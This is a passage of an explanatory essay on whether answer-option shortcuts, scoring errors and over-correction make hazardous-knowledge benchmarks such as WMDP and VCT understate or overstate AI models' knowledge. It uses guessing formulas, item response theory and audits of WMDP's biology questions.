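# Whether benchmark artifacts make hazardous-knowledge tests understate AI capability

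## What hazardous-knowledge tests measure and how their scores are used

A hazardous-knowledge test is a set of questions that indirectly measures knowledge useful for making biological, chemical or cyber weapons. AI developers, government institutes and outside researchers give these tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The scores inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards. A score depends on what the model knows, but also on how people wrote the questions and marked the answers. An artifact is a feature of the test or its scoring that changes the score even though the model's knowledge is the same. Some artifacts raise scores and others lower them, and the direction matters a good deal to an evaluator whose main fear is overlooking a dangerous model.

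Suppose a baking test includes this question: why do bakers often leave sourdough in the refrigerator overnight? The options are (A) to kill the yeast, (B) to dry out the crust, (C) to slow the yeast while bacteria go on producing acids that deepen the flavor, and (D) to save on salt. The correct answer, C, is also by far the longest. A model that picks C may have learned how fermentation works. It may instead have been trained on thousands of exam questions whose writers added qualifications only to the correct option, so that it tends to pick long options on any subject. Or it may have guessed, which succeeds one time in four. The recorded answer is the same in each case, so one correct answer is very weak evidence that the model understands fermentation.

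The length of option C is a shortcut, an artifact that lets a model pick the right answer without the knowledge the question is meant to test. A model can also have the knowledge about dough and still be marked wrong because it wrote its choice in a form that the scoring program could not read.

### Two kinds of test

The best-known public test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an agreed way of scoring them. WMDP has 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. In the original setup, the scoring program counts the letter from A to D to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so every question gets an answer and blind guessing earns about 25%.

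The authors wanted a test that anyone could run without publishing dangerous knowledge, so they collected questions on the precursors, neighbors and components of that knowledge and left out the knowledge itself. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The authors dropped questions that experts flagged as too sensitive, and lawyers helped them check the rest against US export rules.

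The first release was larger, with 4,157 questions according to *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's accompanying announcement. Some scores changed after the set was cut. The same open model, Yi-34B, scored 45.8% on the cyber part in the paper's first version and 49.7% in the later one. The questions differed between the two versions, and details of how the researchers ran them may have too.

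Li and colleagues checked whether WMDP's public questions are a good proxy for more dangerous material by using 122 biology questions that they had removed as too sensitive and kept private. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, were about as accurate on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after a procedure meant to remove hazardous knowledge. They took this as a sign that WMDP is a reasonable proxy. It is some evidence, though from only two models. Both sets also came from the same writing process and used the same four-option format, so any wording that gave away answers in one set would probably do so in the other. The check therefore cannot show whether the models scored similarly because they had similar knowledge of both sets or because they could guess answers from the wording in both.

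Li and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their test. They argue that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. A model can also earn the same mark by memorizing a fact as by understanding it. They suspect that memorized facts are over-represented in the biology part because its writers drew many questions from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. The questions test whether a model retains hazardous knowledge, not whether it would pass that knowledge on in a helpful and timely way. Four-option questions may also miss hazards that appear only in longer, end-to-end trials. Because the test is static while threats change, relying on it alone after removing knowledge from a model "may yield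 a false sense of model safety."

The paper's limitations section does not cover options whose wording gives the answer away. It also barely covers errors that could lower a score, although the claim that a low score is reassuring depends on such errors being few.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, covers laboratory troubleshooting. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a typical question presents an experimental scenario, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The question writers aimed for knowledge that matters in competent lab work and is hard to find through a web search, while leaving out explicitly hazardous material. The July 2026 release has 279 questions, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and 172 of them need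 an image, so a text-only model answers only the other 107.

Each VCT question comes with four to ten statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others, with no partial credit. This makes guessing much less useful, because four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024. A model that selects at random gets a question right about 6% of the time at best and usually far less. Human experts take tests of this type in the same format. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that experts in its trials had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Even virologists average only about 22% on VCT questions from their own sub-areas.

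A percentage therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know the question format. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a private test of practical biology knowledge with 200 questions that have a single right answer and 100 that have several. Four open models scored between 69.5% and 76.5% on the single-answer questions and between 28.7% and 42.2% on the others. Some of that gap may come from difficulty, since the questions differ, but the two sets of scores are not on the same scale. Some developers remove the answer options altogether. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes turning 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols into short-answer ones, which the company considered harder and more realistic. This change also prevents a model from getting questions right by picking the longest option.

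### From score to risk

An evaluator who uses a test result to judge danger goes through four steps: score, knowledge, capability and risk. Each step can introduce a different kind of error.

Errors in the score itself are mostly clerical and unrelated to what the model knows. The answer key may wrongly list A for the sourdough question. The scoring program may fail to find the letter in the model's reply, or may count a refusal as a wrong answer.

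Using a test score to measure a model's knowledge assumes that the model knew the answers it got right and didn't know the ones it got wrong. The first part is false when the model gets a question right through a shortcut or a lucky guess. A few hundred questions also sample only a small part of a field, so a model may know a great deal that the test doesn't cover.

Capability is what a model can do, or help a person do, when well prompted and equipped. A test score can overstate it, since a model could answer an exam question about why cold dough turns sour and still fail to help a beginner whose loaf has just collapsed. A score can also understate it, since a model that answers at once, without tools or time to reason, may look weaker than it would with a patient user. Evaluators call bringing out a model's best performance "elicitation". Meta allowed every model up to 65,536 tokens of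 output (a token is a word or part of one), tried a range of standing instructions and reported the best result. Its own model did best on the text-only biology and chemistry tests with no standing instructions.

The two tests differ in value mainly at this step. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) judged VCT substantially more informative than WMDP about real-world danger. VCT targets practical know-how, while WMDP's questions often seemed to them like science-quiz questions.

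Besides the model, risk depends on who wants to do harm, what materials and equipment they can get, and what they could have learned without AI. Critics of knowledge tests often object that reagents and equipment are the true bottleneck. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease that bottleneck, that some kinds of knowledge help a person get around it, and that knowledge of more dangerous threats raises the expected damage even while the bottleneck remains. These are reasons to keep testing knowledge, but they do not establish how much risk a given score implies.

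Fixing one step does not improve the others. Rewriting every question so that all four options had the same length would make the score a better measure of knowledge, but no better as evidence of whether the model could rescue the loaf.

### What evaluators do with a score

The most demanding use of these tests is to rule out a dangerous capability and conclude that a model doesn't need extra safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* describes two arguments a developer can make: that its model has no dangerous capabilities, or that the model is safe even if it has them. Companies used to make the first argument about biology. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all moved to the second for their most powerful models. Ho and Berg quote Anthropic's statement when it released Claude Opus 4 that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible." ASL-3,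 or AI Safety Level 3, is Anthropic's label for a stricter set of protections, designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain such weapons.

Developers still use tests to rule out dangerous capabilities, but now for graver dangers. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on when models should refuse biology questions, Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.8 has safeguards against helping people with basic training but remains below a higher threshold, for helping experts pursue novel weapons. Such a finding is sound only if low scores reflect low capability. Artifacts that lower scores are therefore most harmful here, because they can help clear a model that should have failed.

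A score can also trigger further evaluation or safeguards. Li and colleagues suggested that a model scoring above some threshold on WMDP could go on to fuller evaluation, such as probing by biosecurity experts. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) activated its ASL-3 protections, including measures aimed narrowly at stopping the model from assisting with certain weapons-related tasks. Triggering such steps requires weaker evidence than ruling out a dangerous capability. Ho and Berg thought that existing evaluations gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but they still thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified because the same evaluations could not exclude the possibility. If a shortcut in the test triggers these steps needlessly, the result is some wasted expert time or some wrongly blocked questions for users.

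Other developers look mainly at how their model ranks against others. Meta tested its Code World Model, a programming model with 32 billion parameters, alongside three open models already available for download. Code World Model generally performed at or below their level, and Meta released it. Reflection AI likewise compared its Beam model with twelve other open models on biology tests before rating Beam's effect on biological risk as limited. In these comparisons, the absolute score matters less than whether an artifact affects all the models alike.

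Researchers also use WMDP to check whether they have removed hazardous knowledge from a model. Li and colleagues designed WMDP partly for this purpose, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists it among the test's uses. The removal procedure, called unlearning, is further training meant to erase hazardous knowledge and leave other knowledge intact. In Li and colleagues' own experiment, unlearning lowered Yi-34B's score on the biology part from 75.3% to 30.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by two points. A low WMDP score is the goal here, but it indicates success only if the knowledge is really gone.

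### Saturation

A test is saturated when so many models score near its top that it no longer tells them apart. WMDP's biology part is close to that point. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 82.2% on it in the 2024 paper. The four open models in Meta's 2026 report range from 78.1% to 86.4%, and the lowest of them is Meta's fairly small programming model, about four points behind GPT-4. The other parts have more room left:

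| WMDP part | GPT-4, 2024 paper | Four open models, Meta's 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 82.2% | 78.1–86.4% |
| Chemistry | 64.7% | 64.6–76.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 55.3% | 61.4–70.5% |

Llama 4 Maverick (86.4%) and gpt-oss-120b (86.3%) have the highest WMDP biology scores in the table and are effectively tied, with margins of error of about two points. They scored 27% and 41% respectively on VCT's text-only questions, so they probably differ in practical knowledge despite the tie on WMDP.

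By mid-2025, Ho and Berg found that most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biology risk had, like WMDP, saturated quickly. Of the three that developers used most, only VCT had not. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the research organization RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed individual tasks using item response theory, a statistical method for estimating how hard each item is and how well it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. Many tasks were no longer informative, but a set of difficult ones still separated models. Recent gains were concentrated in these difficult tasks, which may bear on real-world risk.

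Developers still report the old tests. xAI's card for its Grok 4.6 model, for example, lists WMDP in the same chapter as VCT. This does little harm as long as nobody draws strong conclusions from a saturated test. Ho and Berg say that poor results on these benchmarks are a good sign, while strong results are highly ambiguous. A developer could not use a score of 86% on WMDP's biology part to show that its model lacks hazardous knowledge, and a cleaner test that put the score at 80% or 92% would not change that. An understated score can do harm when it is low enough to reassure someone. On WMDP, such scores come mostly from small models and models that have gone through unlearning. On VCT, where many scores are still in the middle of the range, they could come from a much larger share of the models that developers now release.

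## How a shortcut can make a score too high or too low

A short formula separates what a model knows from its successful guesses and from the marks it loses despite knowing the answer. Call the score S, and call the share of questions whose answers the model knows k. The guess rate, g, is the share the model gets right among questions whose answers it does not know. The loss rate, s, is the share that count as wrong among questions whose answers it does know. Then

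S = k(1 − s) + (1 − k)g

The left-hand term covers known answers that earned their mark, and the right-hand term covers successful guesses. Rearranging gives the quantity that an evaluator wants:

k = (S − g) / (1 − s − g)

Suppose a model scores 60% on a baking test with four options per question. If it guesses blindly when it doesn't know the answer (g = 0.25) and never loses a mark on a question it does know (s = 0), it knows 47% of the answers. If the right options are often conspicuously long, and the model uses that to get 46% of the questions it doesn't know right (g = 0.46), it knows only 26%. If its guesses are blind but wrong answer keys and scoring errors lose it the marks for a tenth of the answers it knows (s = 0.1), it knows 54%. The table gives the share known for these and a few other combinations of g and s, all for a score of 60%.

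| Guess rate (g) | No losses (s = 0) | One known answer in ten lost (s = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 53% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 47% | 54% |
| 0.46 | 26% | 32% |

The guess rate in the top row is below chance, which can happen when the wording of a wrong option attracts guesses.

An evaluator cannot tell from the score alone which cell is right, because the score gives one equation for three unknowns. A model that knows nothing but guesses right 60% of the time (g = 0.60) would score 60%, and so would a model that knows everything but loses 40% of its marks (s = 0.40). The evaluator needs separate evidence about g and s, and even then can usually only estimate a range. If g is between 0.25 and 0.46 and s is between 0 and 0.10, a model that scores 60% knows between 26% and 54% of the answers.

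Losses matter more for strong models than for weak ones because strong models have more known answers to lose. With blind guessing, a 10% loss rate raises the estimated share of answers a model knows from 80% to 92% if it scores 85%, but only from 13% to 15% if it scores 35%. So a few wrong keys cannot give a low score to a model that knows much of the material. That would take a very high loss rate or a guess rate well below chance.

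### Guessing and slipping in educational testing

Test designers in education have dealt with both errors for decades. Item response theory, the method that Ellison and colleagues applied to biology tasks, describes the chance of a correct answer as an S-shaped curve that rises with the test-taker's ability. In the simplest versions the curve runs from 0 to 1. Allan Birnbaum's version has a floor above zero, and it became a common basis for modeling tests with a lot of guessing, according to Pashley (1991), in *An Alternative Three-Parameter Logistic Item Response Model*. Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, added a ceiling below one, since able people sometimes slip. With both changes the curve is

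P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The floor is c and the ceiling is d. Replacing c with g, d with 1 − s and the σ term with k gives the formula for S, applied to one question instead of a whole test. *Item Discrimination, Guessing and Carelessness Asymptotes*, a note on these models, suggests "item guessability" as a better name for the floor and links the ceiling to carelessness. When the test-takers are language models, a low ceiling can have other causes. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted the curve to the answers of 114 models and used low ceilings to find questions with wrong answer keys.

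Designers of tutoring software arrived at the same structure. Corbett and Anderson's *Knowledge tracing* (1994) introduced a model that treats each skill as either learned or not. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* describes two of its parameters, the probability of guessing correctly without the skill and the probability of slipping despite having it. These parameters help determine how likely a correct answer is to reflect knowledge. In the baking example, 78% of the AI model's correct answers come from knowledge if g is 0.25, but only 43% do if g is 0.46.

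Psychometricians have tried to estimate g from the pattern of answers alone, with discouraging results. Wainer (1981), in *Some Standard Errors in Item Response Theory IRT*, showed that estimating this floor from data can make the same data much less accurate for locating a question on the scale. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, also note that data usually give poor estimates of guessing parameters. A common workaround is to fix the floor at one divided by the number of options, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) does when it applies Birnbaum's curve to benchmark scores. That is reasonable for blind guessing, but if the options contain shortcuts, the extra correct answers count as ability.

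We have less evidence about the ceiling. Barton and Lord found that including it improved the fit in only two of four data sets and left students' estimated abilities mostly unchanged. This is some reason to expect small loss rates among people taking those tests, but it is little evidence about a language model that refuses questions or whose replies a program cannot read.

Construct validity is the extent to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what the test is about (the construct). Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, distinguished two threats to it. A test may be too narrow, leaving out important parts of the construct. Or scores may vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, such as differences in the tendency to guess, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. This variance can make scores too high, as when clues in the format let some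 people answer correctly, or too low, as when a history exam demands so much reading that poor readers score below what they know. Messick considered validity a property of how a score is interpreted and acted on, not of the test itself.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AI benchmarks in general in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. Scores can overstate capability because developers can train toward any task that is specified precisely enough to grade, and because test questions leak into training data. They can also understate it, as when an AI agent that could do a task fails because it hit a rate limit or a form it couldn't click through.

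### The case that shortcuts overstate knowledge

The usual view is that a shortcut makes a model look more knowledgeable than it is. The argument needs five premises:

1. Some questions have options that contain a cue unrelated to the subject, such as their length.
2. The cue points to the right option more often than chance.
3. The model follows the cue when it does not know the answer.
4. Following the cue does not cost the model answers that it does know.
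5. Whoever reads the score allows for blind guessing at most.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, the model's guess rate, g, is above 25%. If premise 4 also holds, the loss rate doesn't change, so the score rises by (1 − k)(g − 0.25), where k is the share of answers the model knows. Under premise 5, nobody subtracts this increase. For example, a model that knows 26% of the answers would score about 44% if it guessed blindly on the rest, but 60% if its guess rate were 46%. An evaluator who corrected that 60% only for blind guessing would conclude that the model knows 47% of the answers.

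Premise 3 has good experimental support. In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write longer versions of answer options without adding hints. When people checked 100 of the rewritten questions, they found a problem with one. The researchers then lengthened only the right option in questions from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. The score of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, rose from 60.3% to 89.0%, and GPT-4o's rose from 85.2% to 89.7%. If both models guessed at random on the original questions they couldn't answer, these scores imply that Qwen's guesses were right about 79% of the time on the altered questions and GPT-4o's about 48%. The experiment shows how strongly models respond to length, but not how often real tests contain such cues, because the researchers planted one in every question. The shortcuts that researchers have measured in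 WMDP's biology section suggest that they are fairly common there.

Premises 2, 4 and 5 are easier to doubt. Each way a shortcut could make a test understate capability depends on one of them being false or on a change in what the evaluator compares.

### Cues that point to the wrong answer

A habit of choosing long options raises a model's score only when the long options are correct. When Zhao and colleagues lengthened one wrong option instead, Qwen2.5 1.5B's score fell from 60.3% to 36.3%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 85.2% to 83.3%.

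On the simplest reading, the small model's score fell too far for bad guessing to explain. If the model originally got every question it could answer from knowledge right and guessed blindly on the rest, its score of 60.3% means it could answer 47% of the questions from knowledge. It should then have scored 47% even if every later guess failed. Because it scored 36.3%, it must have got at least 23% of those known questions wrong, so on this reading Premise 4 was false for this model. However, if the original questions already contained helpful cues, the model could answer fewer from knowledge to begin with and may still have got all of those right. Worse guessing could account for GPT-4o's whole drop.

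Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, found a similar bias in models that answer questions about pictures of birds, dogs, aircraft, cars and food. The fairest comparison keeps the right option short and changes only the length of the wrong ones. On bird pictures, with species names left out of the options, GPT-4o scored 62.8% when all four descriptions were short and 45.2% when the three wrong ones were long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54.5% in both cases. Claude did much better when only the right option was long, so a model can benefit from a helpful cue without losing much to a misleading one.

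Blurring the pictures strengthened the bias toward long options, which is consistent with the idea that models rely on length when they have little other information. Atabuzzaman and colleagues also decoded which options one small model favored at successive stages of its computation. On average, it showed almost no preference for long wrong options in the early stages and a clear preference later. In one example, the model favored the correct short option early on but chose a long one as its final answer. This comes close to showing a model lose an answer it had, although a slight early preference is a weak form of knowledge.

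It is hard to predict from the wording alone whether a cue will raise or lower a score. Zhao and colleagues report that models tended to choose the right option when all the wrong ones were longer, perhaps because a single short option also stands out. The picture models in the other study mostly did worse when the wrong options were all longer.

How much this matters for hazardous-knowledge tests depends on whether their cues favor right or wrong answers. Where the correct option tends to be the longest, as in the sourdough question, a preference for length should help more often than it hurts. Efforts to remove the cue can reverse it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering hazardous biology out of a model's training data, describes how its researchers had a language model write new test questions. They told it to keep the options similar in length and to try to avoid making the correct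 answer the longest. If that worked every time, a tested model that chose the longest option whenever it didn't know the answer would always guess wrong. A score of 30% would then mean that it knew 30% of the answers, but an evaluator who applied the usual correction for blind guessing would estimate that it knew only 7%.

### Smaller gaps between models

Even a cue that helps every model can lead to understatement when the evaluator's interest is in how far one model is ahead of another. Let models A and B have the same guess rate and the same loss rate. Their scores are

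S(A) = g + k(A)(1 − s − g)

S(B) = g + k(B)(1 − s − g)

Subtracting one from the other removes the lone g and leaves

S(A) − S(B) = (1 − s − g) × (k(A) − k(B))

The score gap is the knowledge gap multiplied by a number below one, which shrinks as g or s rises. If A's knowledge covers 60% of the questions and B's covers 40%, with no losses, a guess rate of 0.25 gives them scores of 70% and 55%. The 20-point knowledge gap becomes a 15-point score gap. At a guess rate of 0.50, they score 80% and 70%, a gap of 10 points. Both scores rise, but B's rises more because B guesses on more questions.

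If the evaluator knew the rates, dividing the gap by (1 − s − g) would recover the true gap, but it would also magnify random error by the same factor. On a test of 100 questions, the difference between scores of 70% and 55% has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so the 15-point gap is just above two standard errors, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously. A 10-point gap between 80% and 70% is about 1.6 standard errors, so an evaluator could reasonably report no clear difference between two models whose knowledge differed by the same 20 points as before.

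Zhao and colleagues planted a cue in MMLU questions by lengthening the right options. GPT-4o led Qwen2.5 1.5B by 25 points on the original questions, but by less than one point after the change. The gap shrank partly because the small model followed the cue more consistently, which gave it a higher guess rate. Unequal guess rates can even reverse the order of two models. A model that knows 50% of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest scores 62.5%, while one that knows 40% and guesses correctly on 46% of the rest scores 67.6%.

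Real shortcuts have milder effects. *Deep Ignorance* separated the WMDP biology questions that allow shortcuts from a cleaned subset. The open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct led the paper's own baseline model by 21.4 points on the cleaned subset and 15.8 points on the shortcut questions. Four of the six open models in the comparison had the same pattern. For the other two, the lead was one or two points larger on the shortcut questions. The shortcut questions were also easier for every model, which leaves less room for a lead, so the guess rate may not fully explain the smaller lead.

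This form of understatement leaves each model's score too high and does not harm an evaluator who looks only at absolute scores. It matters when a developer argues that its model adds little to what others already offer, as Reflection AI did for Beam.

### Discounting too much

An evaluator who learns that a test has shortcuts can correct for them by assuming a higher guess rate or deleting the suspect questions, but either method can overcorrect. If the model that scored 60% guessed blindly on the questions it couldn't answer, assuming a guess rate of 0.46 lowers the estimate of what it knows from a correct 47% to 26%.

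The evidence for a high guess rate usually comes from a choices-only test, in which the model sees the answer options but not the question. A model can do well on such a test without using a shortcut. Given the options yeast, baking soda, whipped egg whites and salt, a model that knows something about baking may infer that the missing question is which one does not make a batter rise, and choose salt. Messick warned that what counts as irrelevant to a construct is often contentious. This case is an example because the model answered without seeing the question, but did so using the knowledge that the question was meant to test.

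Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, tried to separate the two kinds of success. They had three strong models answer from the options alone and then guess the original question. If the guessed question matched the real one, the researchers did not count a shortcut. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this reduced the share of questions with apparent shortcuts from 83% to 6%. The 6% is uncertain because a language model judged the matches, and it agreed with human labels on shortcuts about 82% of the time. Removing the flagged questions from twelve general benchmarks changed each of the ten tested models' average scores by about half a point at most. Those benchmarks do not include WMDP, whose shortcuts may be more serious, but the result is a good reason not to treat a choices-only score as a guess rate.

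Deleting suspect questions understates what a model knows when those are also the questions it can answer. For example, a baking test might have 100 four-option questions. In 32 of them, the options reveal the answer well enough that a model choosing without the question is right about nine times in ten. In the other 68, the options give no help, so the choices-only score is about 46%. If a model knows exactly those 32 answers and guesses blindly at the rest, it scores 49%. Correcting for blind guessing gives the true figure of 32% known, but using the choices-only score as the guess rate gives 6%. Deleting the 32 questions leaves a score of 25%, the same as blind guessing, so the model appears to know nothing about baking. The example is extreme, but a weaker overlap would produce a smaller error of the same kind, and overlap is likely wherever models use subject knowledge to reconstruct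 the question.

Rewriting questions can introduce new errors. MMLU-Pro, a harder revision of MMLU, adds wrong options written by language models. In Balepur and colleagues' comparison, average scores fell from 79% on the original to 63% on the revision. But they estimate that the share of questions with a supposedly wrong option that is actually correct rose from 10% to 22%. In one question, the right answer was "zero" and a new wrong option was "does not change". Some of the fall in scores is therefore probably due to models being marked wrong more often on questions they know how to answer. An evaluator who attributed the whole fall to the removal of lucky guesses would underestimate what the models know.

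Careful evaluators are most likely to understate capability in this way, because the error comes from trying to correct a real flaw. Measuring the guess rate g more accurately can prevent it, but no correction to the guess rate will recover answers that a model got wrong because of a misleading cue.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula must hold if g and s are a model's own rates on the test in question and every answer is either known or unknown. But nobody observes those rates directly. An evaluator has to estimate them from other models or from all the questions together, which works only if the rates are about the same across models and questions, and often they aren't. In Land and Bikel's data, 12,357 of 19,164 questions had an estimated ceiling above 0.999, while 151 had one of practically zero. An average loss rate of a few percent can therefore combine many sound questions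 with a few on which knowing the answer earns no credit.

The guess rate g and the slip rate s also have to add up to less than one. If they add up to more, a model does better on questions whose answers it doesn't know, and the formula's result is meaningless. *KT Learning Lab 1*, a course on the tutoring models, lists limits that researchers have proposed to prevent this. Corbett and Anderson capped the guess rate at 0.3 and the slip rate at 0.1. A test with a guess rate of 0.46 is well above their cap.

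More fundamentally, knowledge comes in degrees. Zhao and colleagues turned each MMLU question into two statements, one true and one false, and required a model to judge both correctly. Blind guessing earns 25% in this format, as it does with four options, yet GPT-4o's score fell from 84.7% to 59.5%. Taken at face value, the formula that corrects for guessing would mean that GPT-4o knew 80% of the answers in the original format and 46% in the new one. The unfamiliar format may have caused some of the difference. Some probably comes from questions on which GPT-4o could recognize the best of four options without being sure whether a statement was true.

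Fei and colleagues have broader evidence of partial knowledge. Across 189 models' answers to 31,554 questions, they found that wrong choices were far from random, and that weaker and stronger models tended to choose different wrong options. Using only which questions each model got wrong and which wrong options it chose, they could rank the models almost as they did with all the data (a correlation of 0.94). Scoring answers only as right or wrong discards this information.

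Partial knowledge also makes the guess rate harder to interpret. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 baking questions, can narrow another 40 down to two options, and has no idea about the remaining 20. It will score about 65%. With g at 0.25, the formula puts its knowledge at 53%, because it counts some of the partial knowledge as full knowledge. With g at 0.42, the rate at which the model gets the other 60 questions right, the formula gives 40%, the correct share of fully known answers. But an evaluator who attributed the high guess rate to shortcuts would dismiss useful partial knowledge, such as the ability to narrow four possible causes of a collapsed loaf down to two.

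## Evidence that shortcuts raise scores

The most direct evidence about a hazardous-knowledge test comes from an audit of WMDP's biology part. *Deep Ignorance* ran the audit to separate what the paper's models knew from how well they guessed. It first tested the rule of always choosing the longest option, which requires no model. This rule scored 46% on the 1,273 questions, compared with 25% for random guessing.

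The rule uses no biology, so the extra 21 points must come from the way people wrote the options. The right options need not be conspicuously long, since the rule picks the right one even if it is longest by a single letter. The paper prints four questions as examples of shortcuts. The right option is the longest in three of them, but in two of those it is longest by only two characters. A reader would hardly notice that difference, and a model may have picked those options for some other reason.

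The researchers then showed three open models the answer choices without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. All three were right on 405 questions, about 32% of the total. Removing these left a cleaned subset of 868 questions.

Luck explains few of the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly. If the models had guessed blindly, all three would have been right on about 20 questions. At their actual scores, they would all have been right on only about 179 if each model's success were unrelated to the others'. The models must therefore have relied on similar cues, similar knowledge or both.

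The cleaned subset probably still contains some shortcuts, because a question stayed in if one of the three models missed it. Subtracting the 405 removed questions from each model's total shows that the models got 33.5%, 28.7% and 26.8% of the remaining questions right from the options alone. These figures are close to chance partly because the researchers had removed questions these same models got right, so a fourth model might do better.

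### Scoring each answer separately

*Deep Ignorance* also used a second format, called cloze, that doesn't show the model the list of options. In the sourdough example, the program would show the model the question followed by "to kill the yeast" and calculate the probability the model assigns to that answer. It would do the same for the other three answers and count the most probable of the four as the model's choice. Every extra word lowers the total probability of a text, so the program adjusts for length before comparing.

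Some questions make no sense this way, such as those with "all of the above" as an option or those that ask which of several things is worst. The researchers used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 of these and kept the other 1,076.

In the cloze format, a model never sees the options together, so it cannot pick the odd one out or the longest. But it also loses a legitimate aid, which is using knowledge to rule out wrong options. For example, someone who knows that cold slows yeast without killing it can rule out option A. The model may also assign a lower probability to a correct answer in awkward wording than to a wrong one in familiar wording. If a model scores lower in this format, the difference therefore does not measure how much shortcuts had helped it.

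### What the removed questions measure

The 405 removed questions turn out to test biology as well as the ability to exploit wording. *Deep Ignorance* compared a model trained on unfiltered data with an otherwise similar one trained on data with much of the hazardous biology removed:

| WMDP biology questions | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed (405) | 73.33% | 56.79% | 16.5 points |
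| Cleaned subset (868) | 43.20% | 33.87% | 9.3 points |
| All (1,273) | 52.79% | 41.16% | 11.6 points |

Taking biology out of the training data lowered the models' scores on the removed questions by 16.5 points, about five standard errors. If the models had answered those questions from the wording alone, their scores should not have changed.

Filtering might also have lowered scores by removing exam-like text, leaving the model less used to multiple-choice questions. To check this, the researchers trained both models further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that might teach the relevant biology. Both models gained only about two points on the cleaned subset, and the filtered one stayed well behind. The researchers also saw no loss of unrelated abilities, so missing biology knowledge is the best explanation for the drop.

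It is less clear that filtering lowered the score more on the removed questions than on the cleaned subset. The gap between the two drops is under two standard errors, assuming the four scores are independent. With filtering, the model lost about a third of its above-chance points on the removed questions and half on the cleaned subset. This would be expected if success on the removed questions came partly from knowledge of hazardous biology and partly from something filtering left alone, such as shortcuts or general biology.

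The guessing formula gives a rough estimate of the mixture, assuming that filtering took away knowledge without changing the guess rate and that neither model lost marks on answers it knew. The guess rate on the removed questions was then at most 56.8%, the filtered model's score, because any knowledge that model kept could only have raised its score. At that rate, the unfiltered model knew 38% of the answers to the removed questions. It knew about 24% on the cleaned subset, assuming blind guesses there. Cleaning therefore removed questions that the model was more likely to know the answers to.

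Across the two sets, the unfiltered model knew at least 29% of the test. Using only the cleaned subset would give an estimate of 24%, while correcting the full score for blind guessing would give 37%. On the same assumptions, shortcuts added at most about 6 points to the model's score of 52.8%. Subtracting its score on the cleaned subset from its score on the full test gives 9.6 points, which overstates their effect.

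These estimates hold only if filtering left the guess rate unchanged. If a model can use its knowledge of biology to reconstruct a missing question, filtering would also have made it worse at guessing. The unfiltered model's guess rate could then have been above 56.8%, and the shortcuts could have added more than 6 points. The figures also come from one fairly small model, with 6.9 billion parameters, and a more knowledgeable model would gain less from the same shortcuts.

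### What success without the question proves

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a high choices-only score. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) was an early attempt to explain such scores. It tested four open models on only the answer options from MMLU, ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model clearly beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter.

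They then tested several explanations. To look for memorized answers, they showed each question with the correct answer repeated under all four letters, so that only a model that remembered the right letter could do well. The models did little or no better than the baseline. To look for cues within single options, they had models judge each option alone. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw the options together, so they were probably also comparing options.

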